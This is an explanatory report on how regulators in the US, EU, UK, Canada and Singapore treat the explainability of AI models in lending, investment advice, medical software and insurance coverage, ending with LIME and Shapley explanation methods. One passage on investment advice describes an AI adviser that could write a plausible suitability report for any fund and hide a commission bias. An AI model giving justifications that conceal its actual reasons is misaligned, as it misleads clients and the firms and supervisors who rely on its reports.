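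Models that determine a bank's capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses, are trickier, since a bank gains if its model makes loans look safe. For these models, the paper proposes allowing complex ones only for certain kinds of lending, or raising the output floor. Once the international Basel III rules are fully phased in, the risk-weighted assets that a bank calculates with its own models can't fall below 72.5% of what the standard formulas give. Suppose the formulas give €100 million and the bank's model gives €60 million. At a capital requirement of 8%, the bank would need €8 million under the formulas and €4.8 million under its model, which the floor raises to €5.8 million. A floor of 90% for a model that nobody can fully explain would raise it to €7.2 million. The bank could still use the model, but it would reduce the required capital by less.

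One objection is that the gain in accuracy from complex models may be too small to outweigh their opacity. The paper itself cites a Canadian report that casts doubt on whether such models always predict better. According to Jaywing, a consultancy, the PRA has asked firms whether a small improvement justifies the added opacity.

We find two other objections more serious. First, the waiver is only for models whose explainability gap is "limited", but the paper also notes that there is no accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct or complete, so it is hard to see how a supervisor would tell a limited gap from a large one. Second, the safeguards mostly protect the bank. Extra capital covers losses from loans that the model wrongly approved, but doesn't help Marta, whom the model wrongly refused. A banking supervisor also generally can't waive her rights under credit or data protection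 law.

### Canada, Britain, Singapore and Europe's insurers

Other authorities have mostly kept generative AI within their guidance, and several already accept some version of the trade.

| Guidance | Applies to | Generative AI | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: SR 26-2 | Mainly banks above $30 billion | Excluded | Since April 2026, not enforceable |
| Canada: Guideline E-23 | Federally regulated banks and insurers | Included | From 1 May 2027 |
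| UK: SS1/23 | Banks that use their own models to set capital | Not excluded | Since May 2024 |
| Singapore: AI risk guidelines | All financial institutions | Included | Consultation draft, November 2025 |
| EU: insurance authority's opinion | Insurers' AI outside the AI Act's high-risk class | Included | Since August 2025 |

Canada's guideline is perhaps the most direct about the need to understand models. In the 2023 draft, the banking supervisor expected validators to make sure the people concerned could understand a model. The final version names AI and machine learning in its definition of a model. In July 2026, Friesen wrote in *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how* that Canadian banks and insurers had less than a year to be able to show regulators how their AI makes decisions.

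The PRA's SS1/23 has no separate regime for AI. Its definition of a model allows for qualitative outputs, so SS1/23 can cover a system that writes text, whereas the American definition requires a numerical estimate. In October 2025 the PRA and risk managers from 21 firms discussed how to apply SS1/23 to AI, including validation and explainability, according to QA Financial's *BoE sharpens focus on AI governance and testing in financial services*.

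The Monetary Authority of Singapore's draft would have firms inventory their AI and match their controls, including explainability, to how much harm each use could do, how complex it is and how much the firm relies on it.

The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority covers some systems that the AI Act does not, including software that checks claims. It says national supervisors should expect insurers to be able to explain the results of these systems in a way that suits the audience. If a system is too complex to explain fully, the insurer can compensate with other measures, such as tighter limits on the system and human oversight.

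The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the financial authorities of the major economies, made a similar proposal in June 2026. Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB consults on sound practices for responsible adoption of AI* (2026) lists among the draft practices choosing more explainable AI where feasible, or otherwise considering "compensating controls".

### Is human review a good substitute?

Human oversight appears on nearly every list of compensating measures, but some officials now doubt one common form of it, in which people review individual outputs. According to *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, May 2026), executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board thought such review inadequate and considered it more important for firms to remain accountable for the system overall.

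The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) covers three meetings with banks and insurers in late 2025. Several participants said that agentic AI challenged the idea of a "human-in-the-loop", and that the traditional emphasis on how inputs lead to outputs "wasn't tenable" for increasingly complex models. They wanted more weight on testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes. Their firms would save money if supervisors agreed, but they may still be right.

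If a lender gets 10,000 applications a day and a reviewer spends three minutes on each, reviewing them all takes 500 hours a day, or more than 60 full-time employees. Reviewing a random 1% takes five hours a day. The sample may well reveal that the model mishandles a whole class of applicants, but there is a 99% chance that it misses a particular applicant with a mixed-up credit file. An executive who is accountable for the system can set an acceptable error rate and switch the model off when it exceeds that rate, but doing so doesn't involve judging that applicant's case.

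The European Banking Authority, by contrast, has met national supervisors to make sure that bankers adequately oversee work they hand to AI, including repetitive back-office tasks, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs' AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs* (2026). The two positions may be closer than they seem, since "adequate" oversight could mean monitoring the process rather than checking every file.

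### Why this fund suits this client

Firms that give investment advice have a separate duty to explain it, which is older than the AI rules and in one respect more demanding. Under the EU's markets directive, MiFID II, a firm must find out what the client knows about investing, what losses they can bear and what they want to achieve. Before the trade, it must explain to a retail client, in a suitability report, how the recommendation fits those facts. Under the detailed rules, the firm is no less responsible when software gives some or all of the advice.

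Say Jonas, who is 58, wants to invest €40,000 and will need it in four years to help his daughter buy a flat. An AI adviser recommends a fund that is 80% shares. A list showing that his age, income and past trades affected the ranking would describe the model but wouldn't satisfy the directive. The report has to explain why the fund suits his four-year timeframe and the loss he can afford. It probably can't do so honestly, since a 30% fall just before he needs the money would leave him €12,000 short.

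The firm must therefore justify the recommendation, which is different from explaining how the system reached it. Suppose the system recommended a short-term bond fund because clients like Jonas tended to buy it. A report that cites his four-year horizon would justify the advice without mentioning the actual reason. That might be acceptable if the fund suits him. But if the system can write a plausible suitability report for any fund it picks, the reports don't protect the firm from bad recommendations, so someone has to test the recommendations separately.

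In the United States, Regulation Best Interest has applied to brokers since June 2020. A broker must understand the risks, rewards and costs of a recommendation, have a reasonable basis for believing that it is in the particular customer's best interest, and not put its own interests first. Brokers must disclose their conflicts of interest, but the Securities and Exchange Commission did not require them to write down the basis for every recommendation. An American in Jonas's position might therefore never receive the written reasons that Jonas gets in Europe. Many automated advisers in the US are registered investment advisers rather than brokers, and owe their clients a fiduciary duty under a 1940 law.

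The ban on putting the firm's interests first requires the firm to know what influences the model's rankings. A model trained to increase revenue may learn to rank funds with higher commissions slightly above equally suitable ones, and each suitability report could still be accurate. To find the bias, the firm would have to compare rankings with and without the commission data, or check across thousands of clients whether the model favours funds that pay the firm more.

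## What must medical AI and insurers' coverage tools explain?

In the United States, whether software counts as a medical device can depend on how well its maker explains it. When software helps an insurer refuse to pay for care, the law mostly requires the insurer to give reasons about the patient and to have a human make the decision.

### Four criteria for escaping device regulation

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to clear or approve most AI medical devices before companies can sell them. In December 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act took some software that advises clinicians out of the legal definition of a device. Software qualifies if it meets all four of these criteria, given here in simplified form:

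1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a signal or pattern from a sensor or monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" for the recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

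The maker judges whether its software qualifies for the exemption, but if the FDA later disagrees, it can treat the product as an unauthorised device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance dated 29 January, sets out how the agency interprets the criteria. The exemption covers only advice to professionals. Software that gives the same advice to patients is a device, although the FDA chooses not to enforce the rules for some low-risk products.

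### What a doctor needs in order to review the basis

To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that the maker provide:

- the software's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for
- the medical information it needs, how to obtain it and how good the data must be
- a plain-language account of the general method, the data behind it and the results of clinical validation, so that doctors can judge whether it suits their own patients
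- for each patient, the relevant facts and anything missing or unexpected in the input.

These recommendations apply to software of any complexity, including proprietary software. The agency also warns against information overload and suggests putting the most relevant information first.

In one FDA example, a program lists treatment options for a patient with end-stage kidney disease. It names the clinical guidelines it follows, shows how the patient's data match the guidelines' criteria and reports any missing data. The doctor can review the basis for the options, so the FDA doesn't consider the program a medical device.

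The other program suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, and its label describes its purpose, users and outputs. The FDA considers the program a device only because it doesn't adequately disclose which information it takes from the patient's record, whether the training and validation data were independent, or which variables most influenced the recommendation.

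The kidney program's basis is a set of guidelines that a doctor can look up outside the software. The mammogram program's basis is a set of patterns learned from 100,000 cases, and its maker would probably have to use a post-hoc explanation to identify the key variables. The FDA says some makers may need usability tests to find out whether clinicians can review the basis, but it doesn't describe any test of whether the listed variables drove the output. If the list names breast density, a doctor can check that the density is recorded correctly, but not that it affected the model's output. Experiments can test whether clinicians are able to judge a basis at all when it is shown to them.

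The exemption also sets no minimum accuracy. The maker should describe its validation results, but the FDA doesn't review them before the software goes on sale. A clearly labeled program may therefore reach hospitals with less scrutiny than a more accurate one that nobody can explain.

### The new tolerance for a single recommendation

Under the FDA's previous guidance, from 2022, software generally counted as a medical device if it gave a single specific recommendation or a risk score for a disease. The agency reasoned that such an output directs a doctor's judgement, while a list of options supports it. This gave makers a reason to add options that no sensible doctor would choose, so that their software would not count as a device.

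The FDA still thinks software that gives a single specific output fails the third criterion. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the criteria, the agency now says it won't enforce the device rules. The software is still legally a device, so the FDA could reverse this policy without a change in the law.

One of the FDA's examples is a program that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test for a hormone linked to heart strain. The FDA won't enforce the device rules for this program, but it will if the program instead predicts the risk of an event in the next 24 hours, even if the inputs and the on-screen explanation stay the same. Adding genetic variants without an established link to the recommendation would also bring the program under device oversight, because a doctor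 can't use such variants to judge the risk.

The guidance contains several similar pairs:

| FDA won't enforce device rules if software... | FDA will enforce them if it... |
|---|---|
| Suggests an antibiotic from symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotics | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
| Summarises a radiologist's findings and suggests a diagnosis | Also analyses the image to produce the findings |
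| Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Does so for acute back pain after an injury |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death in hospital from near-real-time measurements, to guide immediate care |

It can be hard to tell whether only one option is appropriate. The FDA accepts a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable", but the software's own calculation may be the main reason they look improbable. If that calculation is wrong, the software may not show the doctor the correct diagnosis.

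### When there is no time to review anything

The FDA doesn't think software for urgent decisions can meet the fourth criterion, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. It also says urgency increases automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when it is wrong.

The 2022 guidance placed this limit under the third criterion. The FDA moved it to the fourth on 6 January 2026, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), which concludes that the agency's overall approach to such software hasn't changed. The National Law Review noticed that the new text still mentioned urgency under the third criterion in at least one place and suggested that this was an oversight. The 29 January version removed such references as a minor correction.

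Covington points out that the agency hasn't defined "time-critical", so makers have to infer the boundary from examples. Predictions about the next 24 hours count as time-critical, while predictions about the 90 days after a transplant don't. Software that uses daily heart rate and blood pressure to predict whether a patient with heart failure will need hospital care also counts, even though its users may have hours or days to respond.

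The sepsis alert on the surgical ward is an easier case because the FDA specifically lists software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm as a device. Even if the maker put an accurate list of factors beside the alert and attached every validation study, the nurse who sees it at 3:10 a.m. couldn't be expected to read them before acting.

### Images, signals and evidence of performance

Software that analyses X-rays, heart tracings or continuous glucose readings is a device no matter how well its maker explains it. A single blood glucose result is medical information under the second criterion, but a stream of readings from a sensor is a pattern, so software that analyses it fails the first. The FDA acknowledges that the two lie on a continuum. It treats hourly oxygen and heart-rate measurements as a pattern, but generally not the vital signs a nurse takes at separate appointments.

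The FDA judges medical AI devices mainly on evidence that they work. The maker of an X-ray system usually compares it with a similar device already on the market and tests it on images not used in training. For some uses, the maker also measures whether radiologists find more disease with the system than without it. Suppose a system detects 94 of 100 collapsed lungs and raises a false alarm on 6 of 100 scans without one. The FDA can weigh those figures against the risks without knowing why the system marked any particular scan.

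In June 2024 the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published guiding principles on transparency for devices that use machine learning. The agencies say makers should tell users, and where appropriate patients and hospital managers, what the device is for, how it fits into clinical work, how well it performs, and what its known risks and limitations are, including gaps in the data and patient groups that the training data represented poorly. Makers should also tell users about updates and present information when users need it, for instance through an on-screen warning.

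The principles aren't binding, and they recommend describing the device's logic only when it is available. They treat explainability as one part of transparency, so a maker can follow most of them without explaining a single output. Test results may be more useful to a hospital than explanations of individual outputs. A hospital whose patients are mostly over 80 needs to know if a system missed twice as many tumours in that age group, and a coloured patch on one patient's scan won't show that.

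### A label for predictive tools, and its removal

Hospitals also use many predictive tools inside their electronic health records. Another federal agency, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), certifies record software. Certification is voluntary for software makers, but hospitals need certified software for some Medicare programmes. More than 96% of US hospitals use certified software, according to government figures in Healthcare Finance News' *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final rule*.

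Since January 2025, ONC's HTI-1 rule has required certified software that offers a predictive tool to show users 31 "source attributes" of the tool. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describes them as a label covering who built and paid for the tool, its intended use, training data, validation, performance, known risks, and maintenance plans. The attributes describe the tool as a whole and don't explain why it gave a particular patient a readmission risk of 72%.

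In December 2024, ONC was still promoting the label. Its *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) urged clinicians to tell their managers and software makers to "show me the source attributes!" A year later, ONC proposed removing the label in a proposal called HTI-5. It would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revised seven, including the one that contained the label, according to ONC's fact sheet *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*.

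ONC finalised HTI-5 in October 2026. The rule removes 14 criteria, fewer than half of those ONC had proposed to remove, but it does abolish the label. It also ends makers' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools as a condition of certification, as Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review for Congress. Until then, the label is still a certification requirement.

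ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the labels while treating patients, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the FDA and anti-discrimination rules should address the safety of algorithms. Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of commenters opposed removing the labels. Some replied that the labels were mainly for the hospital staff who buy, approve and monitor software. That seems right, since a nurse is unlikely to read about training data during a shift, but a purchasing committee comparing two sepsis tools might. Low use at the bedside is therefore weak evidence that the committee doesn't need the label.

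The estimated saving of $1.55 billion also doesn't show how much makers spent on the labels, because it covers the whole rule, including changes unrelated to AI. Pennic explains that the figure is the present value of saving about $108 million a year forever.

Nonalgorithmic slightly overstates the regulatory gap when it warns that many tools in health records fall outside the FDA's review, leaving only the anti-discrimination rule. Decision-support software is exempt from device regulation only if clinicians can review the basis of its recommendations, and the information the FDA recommends for this purpose overlaps heavily with the label. But no agency checks that information before the tool goes on sale.

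The anti-discrimination rule, issued under the Affordable Care Act, requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to find out whether their decision tools use inputs such as race, sex or age, and to reduce any resulting risk of discrimination. The label was an obvious place to check for those inputs, and ONC had presented it as a way to help clinicians comply. Hospitals can still demand the same information in their contracts. A large university hospital will probably get it, but a rural hospital with one IT manager may not know to ask.

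### The EU's duties for makers of medical AI

In the US, makers of medical AI can avoid device regulation partly by providing explanations. In the EU, a medical AI system that qualifies as high-risk must meet the device rules and also be understandable to its users.

Article 13 of the AI Act requires the maker to design a high-risk system so that the organisation using it can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The maker must supply instructions that state the system's purpose, its accuracy, the circumstances in which it may be dangerous and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups of people. If the system can provide information that helps explain its outputs, the instructions must describe that capability.

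It's not clear whether this requires an explanation of each output. The maker of a chest X-ray system could argue that a radiologist can interpret "probability of pneumonia: 81%" if told in the instructions how often such a score is right. A stricter regulator might require the system to also show which part of the lung raised the score. The wording on explanations applies only "where applicable", which favours the maker, but the answer may depend on unfinished technical standards.

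Article 14 requires the maker to build the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or override the output, and stop the system safely. The hospital must assign this oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. These duties make it possible for a doctor to reject a recommendation, but a hospital could comply with them and still have a doctor who accepts every one.

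The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which already applies, is closer to the FDA's approach. It requires clinical evidence, reliable and repeatable performance, risk management, and instructions that disclose the remaining risks. It has no general requirement to explain individual outputs. Once the AI Act's duties for devices begin, an independent assessor is supposed to check compliance with both sets of rules in one procedure. If the reform of the device rules takes medical devices out of the AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 in their present form may never apply to most of these systems.

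### What a European patient can ask for

Article 86 of the AI Act gives a right to an explanation only for uses listed in Annex III. Most medical AI is high-risk because it is a regulated device, rather than because Annex III lists it. If an AI system misses a tumour on a woman's scan, she therefore has no right under Article 86 to an explanation of the system's role. She might have one if software ranked her too low in an emergency department's queue, because Annex III lists emergency triage.

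The GDPR gives her more, but much of it concerns her data. She can ask the hospital for a copy of her personal data, including examination results and doctors' assessments. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that a patient can get a first copy of her medical records free without giving a reason. If the hospital stored the AI system's score for her scan, that score is also information about her, so she can probably get it.

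She could generally learn about the logic behind the score only by showing that it amounted to a solely automated decision with a significant effect on her. The decision is normally not solely automated if a radiologist reads the scan and writes the report. Her lawyer could cite the SCHUFA case and argue that the hospital "draws strongly" on the score, for example if no doctor looks at scans that the software marks as normal. In that case the hospital would also need her explicit consent or a specific legal basis, since the GDPR restricts automated decisions based on health data.

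### What a US insurer must put in a denial

The FDA doesn't review the software that insurers use to decide what to pay for. Patients instead rely on rules about denials, and most of those rules are older than the software.

Federal rules require employers' health plans to explain a denial in a written notice that gives the specific reasons and the plan terms behind it. The Affordable Care Act extended these rules to most other private plans. If the insurer relied on an internal guideline, it must provide the guideline or offer a free copy. If it considers the treatment medically unnecessary, it must explain how it applied the plan's terms to the patient's circumstances, or offer to do so for free. The notice must also explain how to appeal.

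Suppose Ruth's health plan refuses to pay for a knee MRI because its guideline requires six weeks of physiotherapy first and her file doesn't show any. The denial notice states this reason, so she can check it. If she did have physiotherapy and the clinic forgot to send the record, she can win her appeal without knowing whether software or a nurse compared her file with the guideline.

The notice is less useful if a model flagged Ruth's request because similar requests had often been unnecessary, and an employee then found a guideline that supported a refusal. The guideline may justify the denial, but it doesn't explain why the plan looked for a reason to refuse her. Ruth can request the documents that the plan considered or generated in making the decision, even if it didn't rely on them. That seems to include the model's output, if the plan kept it, but few patients are likely to know they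 can ask for these documents.

Since January 2026, many government-funded plans and insurers on the federal marketplace have also had to give doctors a specific reason when they refuse prior authorisation (approval before treatment) for anything except drugs. The reason helps the doctor correct the request, but the insurer doesn't have to disclose how its software works.

### Medicare Advantage and the individual patient

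Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that provide Medicare benefits, mainly to people over 65. Since January 2024, they have had to base decisions about medical necessity on Medicare's coverage criteria and on the patient's medical history, doctor's recommendations and clinical notes. Where Medicare's criteria are incomplete, a plan may add its own, but it must publish them with the supporting evidence. Before a plan issues a denial on medical grounds, a doctor or other health professional with relevant expertise must review it.

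In February 2024 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, said that a plan may use an algorithm to help make coverage decisions. But a plan breaks the rule if its algorithm decides coverage based on a large dataset instead of the individual's circumstances.

For example, a health plan's software might predict, based on similar patients, that a 79-year-old recovering from a broken hip will need 16 days in a nursing facility. The plan can use the prediction to prepare for his discharge, but it can't stop paying on day 17 just because the predicted time is up. It has to establish from his own condition, such as whether he still needs two nurses to get out of bed, that he no longer meets the criteria for this level of care.

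If Harold appeals the end of his coverage, the plan must give him a detailed explanation that includes the coverage rule and the facts about him that make it apply. The rules don't specifically require the plan to mention the 16-day prediction. He can dispute a claim that he walks unaided, but he may not discover that the plan began looking for evidence of recovery because day 16 was approaching. Lawsuits over coverage denials have depended on this distinction between the plan's stated reasons and what prompted its review.

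CMS proposed more explicit rules on AI for these plans in November 2024 but left them out of the final rule in April 2025. The plans must still consider individual circumstances.

### State laws on AI in coverage decisions

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, regulates the software more directly. An AI tool that an insurer uses to assess medical necessity must use the patient's medical history and individual circumstances, not just data about a group. The insurer must periodically review the tool's performance and let state regulators inspect the tool. Software can still approve a request by itself, but only a doctor or another licensed professional competent in the relevant medical issues may deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity.

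California already required insurers to give patients a clear explanation of a denial, including the clinical reasons and the criteria they used. SB 1120 doesn't add a right for patients to learn which factors moved the model. Other states have passed similar laws:

| Law | Main rule on denials | In effect since |
|---|---|---|
| Texas SB 815 | An automated system may not make a denial, "wholly or partly" | September 2025 |
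| Maryland HB 820 | AI may not deny, delay or modify care | October 2025 |
| Nebraska LB 77 | AI may not be the sole basis for a denial on medical necessity, and insurers must disclose their use of it | January 2026 |
| Arizona HB 2175 | A medical director must review each denial on medical necessity and use independent judgement | July 2026 |

The wording of state law matters when software recommends a denial and a doctor agrees. In Nebraska, the insurer can point to the doctor's review to show that AI wasn't the sole basis for the denial. In Texas, a patient could argue that the software had partly made the decision. The insurer would reply that the software only gave advice, and the outcome would probably depend on what the doctor looked at and for how long.

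These laws also don't cover many patients. States generally can't apply their insurance laws to health plans that employers fund themselves, which cover about two-thirds of Americans with insurance through work. Federal law overrides most state rules for Medicare Advantage. SB 1120 may therefore not protect Ruth, even if she lives in California.

A Medicare pilot offers some evidence of how much human review changes AI decisions. The pilot, WISeR, runs in six states and uses AI from private vendors to help decide on prior authorisation. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the share rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed cases, according to records that Nonalgorithmic discusses. Clinicians therefore approved 58% of the requests that the AI had not approved (22 of every 38).

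The figures suggest these reviewers weren't simply confirming what the software recommended. They don't show that the software was wrong 22 times, since a vendor can set it to approve only the clearest cases and pass the rest to a human. They also don't show that the remaining 16 denials were right. The vendors earn part of their pay from savings on denied care, which gives them a reason to deny too much.

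In the pilot's first three months, CMS sent compliance demands to four of the six vendors over problems including late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials. CMS didn't announce the demands. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, obtained records of them through a lawsuit and published the records in October 2026.

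## How do explanation methods turn a model's output into reasons?

A lender or device maker that has to give reasons for a model's output needs a way to derive them from the model. With a scorecard, it can subtract the points received on each factor from a reference value. With other models, developers usually fit a simpler model that approximates the original near the case, assign each input a share of the output, search for a small change to the inputs that would reverse the result or, for images, highlight the regions that influenced the output.

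### Points lost on a scorecard

To find the reasons for a refusal, the lender sets a reference number of points for each factor, subtracts the applicant's points and lists the factors with the largest gaps. A common practice is to use the best possible values, or nearly the best, as the reference, according to *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the US bank Wells Fargo.

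The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the official interpretations of Regulation B, describes two other reference points. A lender may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants whose total was at or slightly above the passing score, or with the average for all applicants. It may also use any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of either comparison.

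When Marta is compared with the average applicant, her main reason is payment history. People who only just passed tend to have blemished files too. If they average 28 points for card use and 22 for payment history, Marta's scores of 5 and 15 put her 23 points behind them on card use and only 7 behind on payment history, so card use becomes the main reason. The lender could list either factor first and still follow the commentary.

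### When two problems compound

Now suppose the lender replaces the scorecard with a model that predicts the risk of default, and refuses anyone above 20%. For people otherwise like Marta, the model predicts:

| | Low card use | High card use |
|---|---|---|
| No missed payment | 5% | 10% |
| Missed payment | 15% | 40% |

Marta has a missed payment and high card use, so her predicted risk is 40% and the lender refuses her. A missed payment alone adds 10 percentage points to the 5% risk of an applicant with neither problem, and high card use alone adds 5. If the two effects added up, her risk would be 20% and she would get the loan. The other 20 points appear only when the problems occur together. A scorecard or list of reasons that treats each factor separately can't represent this, so every explanation method needs a rule for assigning those 20 points.

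### LIME: a simple model around one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed a method called LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". It treats the model as a sealed box and works as follows:

1. Describe the case as a list of features that a person can recognise, each of which can be switched on or off.
2. Create many variants of the case by switching some features off at random.
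3. Run every variant through the model and record the output.
4. Give each variant a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original case and σ is a width that the developer chooses. Close variants count for more.
5. Fit a linear formula with only a few features to the weighted results. Its coefficients are the explanation.

Marta's file has only four variants, the cells of the table. If σ is so large that all four count equally, the best-fitting formula gives 20 points to the missed payment and 15 to card use, but it puts her risk at 35%, while the model predicts 40%. If each change to her file cuts a variant's weight to a third, the coefficients become 25 and 20. As σ shrinks further, they approach 30 and 25, the drops in risk from removing one problem and leaving the other. A formula with those coefficients is accurate for Marta's file and for the variants with one problem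 removed, but it gives someone with neither problem a risk of minus 15%.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the model bends sharply near the case, there may be no faithful linear formula. They suggest measuring how well the formula fits the variants and showing the user the result. Nair and colleagues object that, in lending, an explanation of a refusal compares the applicant with someone the lender would accept. If the two are far apart, a formula that is accurate only near the applicant won't account for the difference.

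LIME can still reveal a badly flawed model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell whether newsgroup messages were about Christianity or atheism, and it was right on 94% of messages held back from training. Its accuracy did not reveal that it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting", but LIME did. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism.

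### Shapley values and SHAP

The economist Lloyd Shapley devised a rule in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture among its members. Applied to a model, the rule starts from a baseline case and switches the inputs one at a time to the applicant's values. Each input gets credit for the resulting change in output. Because this credit depends on the order of the switches, the rule averages it over all possible orders.

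Starting from someone with neither problem, Marta's refusal works out like this:

| Order | Missed payment | High card use |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payment first | 15 − 5 = 10 | 40 − 15 = 25 |
| Card use first | 40 − 10 = 30 | 10 − 5 = 5 |
| Average | 20 | 15 |

The attributions add up to 35 percentage points, the difference between 5% and 40%. Twenty of those points come from the combination of the two problems, and the rule splits them equally between the two.

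For n inputs, the attribution of input i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs. The value v(S) is the model's output when only the inputs in S have the applicant's values, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The factorial fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i. With two inputs, both fractions are one half. With 20 inputs, the formula requires evaluating about a million combinations for each applicant, so developers often use approximations.

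Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced a version of Shapley's rule called SHAP. They proved that Shapley's rule is the only way to divide an output into a sum of attributions that has three properties. The attributions and the starting value must add up to the model's output. An absent input must get zero. If the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its attribution must not fall.

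They also showed that a regression like LIME's yields Shapley values if it uses one particular set of weights. These weights force the formula to match the model's output exactly for the applicant and for the baseline. Marta's formula must therefore give 40% with both problems and 5% with neither, and the best fit to the other two cells again gives 20 and 15 percentage points.

The proof guarantees a unique attribution only after someone has defined v(S), which means deciding what values to give the inputs that are not in S. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) show in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that different definitions can give very different attributions, so the proof alone can't settle which one is right.

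### Which applicant to compare with

In the calculation above, the absent inputs took the values of someone with neither problem. Other baselines are just as possible:

| Baseline | Risk at baseline | Missed payment | High card use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 5% | 20 | 15 |
| High card use only | 10% | 30 | 0 |
| Missed payment only | 15% | 0 | 25 |
| All applicants | 8.5% | 18.5 | 13 |

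Every row is true of the same model and the same applicant, but the points depend on the baseline person. If the baseline person already has high card use, Marta's high card use makes no difference, and her missed payment gets all 30 points. If the baseline person already has a missed payment, her card use gets all 25 points.

The last row is for a population in which 70% of applicants have neither problem, 10% have only a missed payment, 15% have only high card use and 5% have both. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) proves that attributions against a whole population equal the average of the attributions against each member, provided that the values filled in for absent inputs don't depend on the inputs already switched. So the last row is the weighted average of the rows above it and a row of zeros for people who have both problems.

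This table has a counterpart for each comparison group in the Regulation B commentary. The accepted applicants closest to the 20% limit are those with only a missed payment, at 15%. A lender that compares Marta with them would name card use and give the missed payment no weight, while one that compares her with all applicants would put the missed payment first. The commentary also forbids leaving out any factor that was a principal reason, and Marta would have got the loan if she hadn't missed a payment. A notice that named only card use would therefore be hard to defend, even though the commentary describes the comparison behind it.

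The commentary assumes that every factor has its own score, which isn't true of this model. The CFPB wrote in an archived blog post, *Innovation spotlight*, that the two example methods dated from 1982 and that there might be uncertainty about how they applied to AI models. According to a banner now on the post, its account of the law is incomplete. Neither the commentary nor the post specifies which comparison a lender should use when the two give different results.

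The main reason given for refusing credit may often depend on which applicants the refused person is compared with. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) simulated credit files, trained a tree model on them and compared each refused applicant with 50 people from the same narrow band just above the pass mark. They chose the 50 either at random or by how similarly the model treated them to the applicant. Switching between these methods changed the main reason for 32% of refusals. Replacing the trained model with the true risk formula behind the simulation changed it for only about 7%.

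One of Sudjianto and Burakov's applicants had a recent payment more than 90 days late and was using 53% of her card limits. When she was compared with the random group, late payments were by far the largest factor, and her card debt counted slightly in her favour. The similar applicants also had late payments but used only 27% of their limits on average, so when she was compared with them, card debt was the largest factor. Sudjianto and Burakov chose this case because it was the most extreme of its kind.

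Using an average baseline can also produce an explanation that doesn't address the applicant's question. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) describes a woman in a German credit dataset whose predicted outcome was above the average of 0.7 but who wanted to know how to improve it. Attributions against the average would explain why she did better than average, which wouldn't help her improve her outcome.

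Another approach fills in the absent inputs using people who match the applicant closely on the inputs already switched. If the applicant has missed a payment, the method draws the value for card use from people who have also missed a payment. This avoids implausible combinations, such as a €9,000 card balance with a €2,000 limit. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes this approach as the standard form.

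However, the conditional method can attribute part of a prediction to inputs the model doesn't use. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a model to predict the progression of diabetes from ten inputs, of which the finished model used three. The conditional method still gave the other seven non-zero attributions because they were correlated with those three. That can be acceptable for a researcher who wants to know which measurements carry information, but on an adverse action notice it could produce a reason based on a factor the model never scored, which Regulation B forbids. Baseline attributions give unused inputs exactly zero, so they seem safer for lenders, even though they rely on implausible hypothetical applicants.

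### Searching for a change that reverses the result

A counterfactual explanation avoids dividing the score altogether. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) sets out a search for a changed set of inputs, x′, that is as close as possible to the applicant's inputs, x, and gets the desired output, y′. The computer minimises:

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

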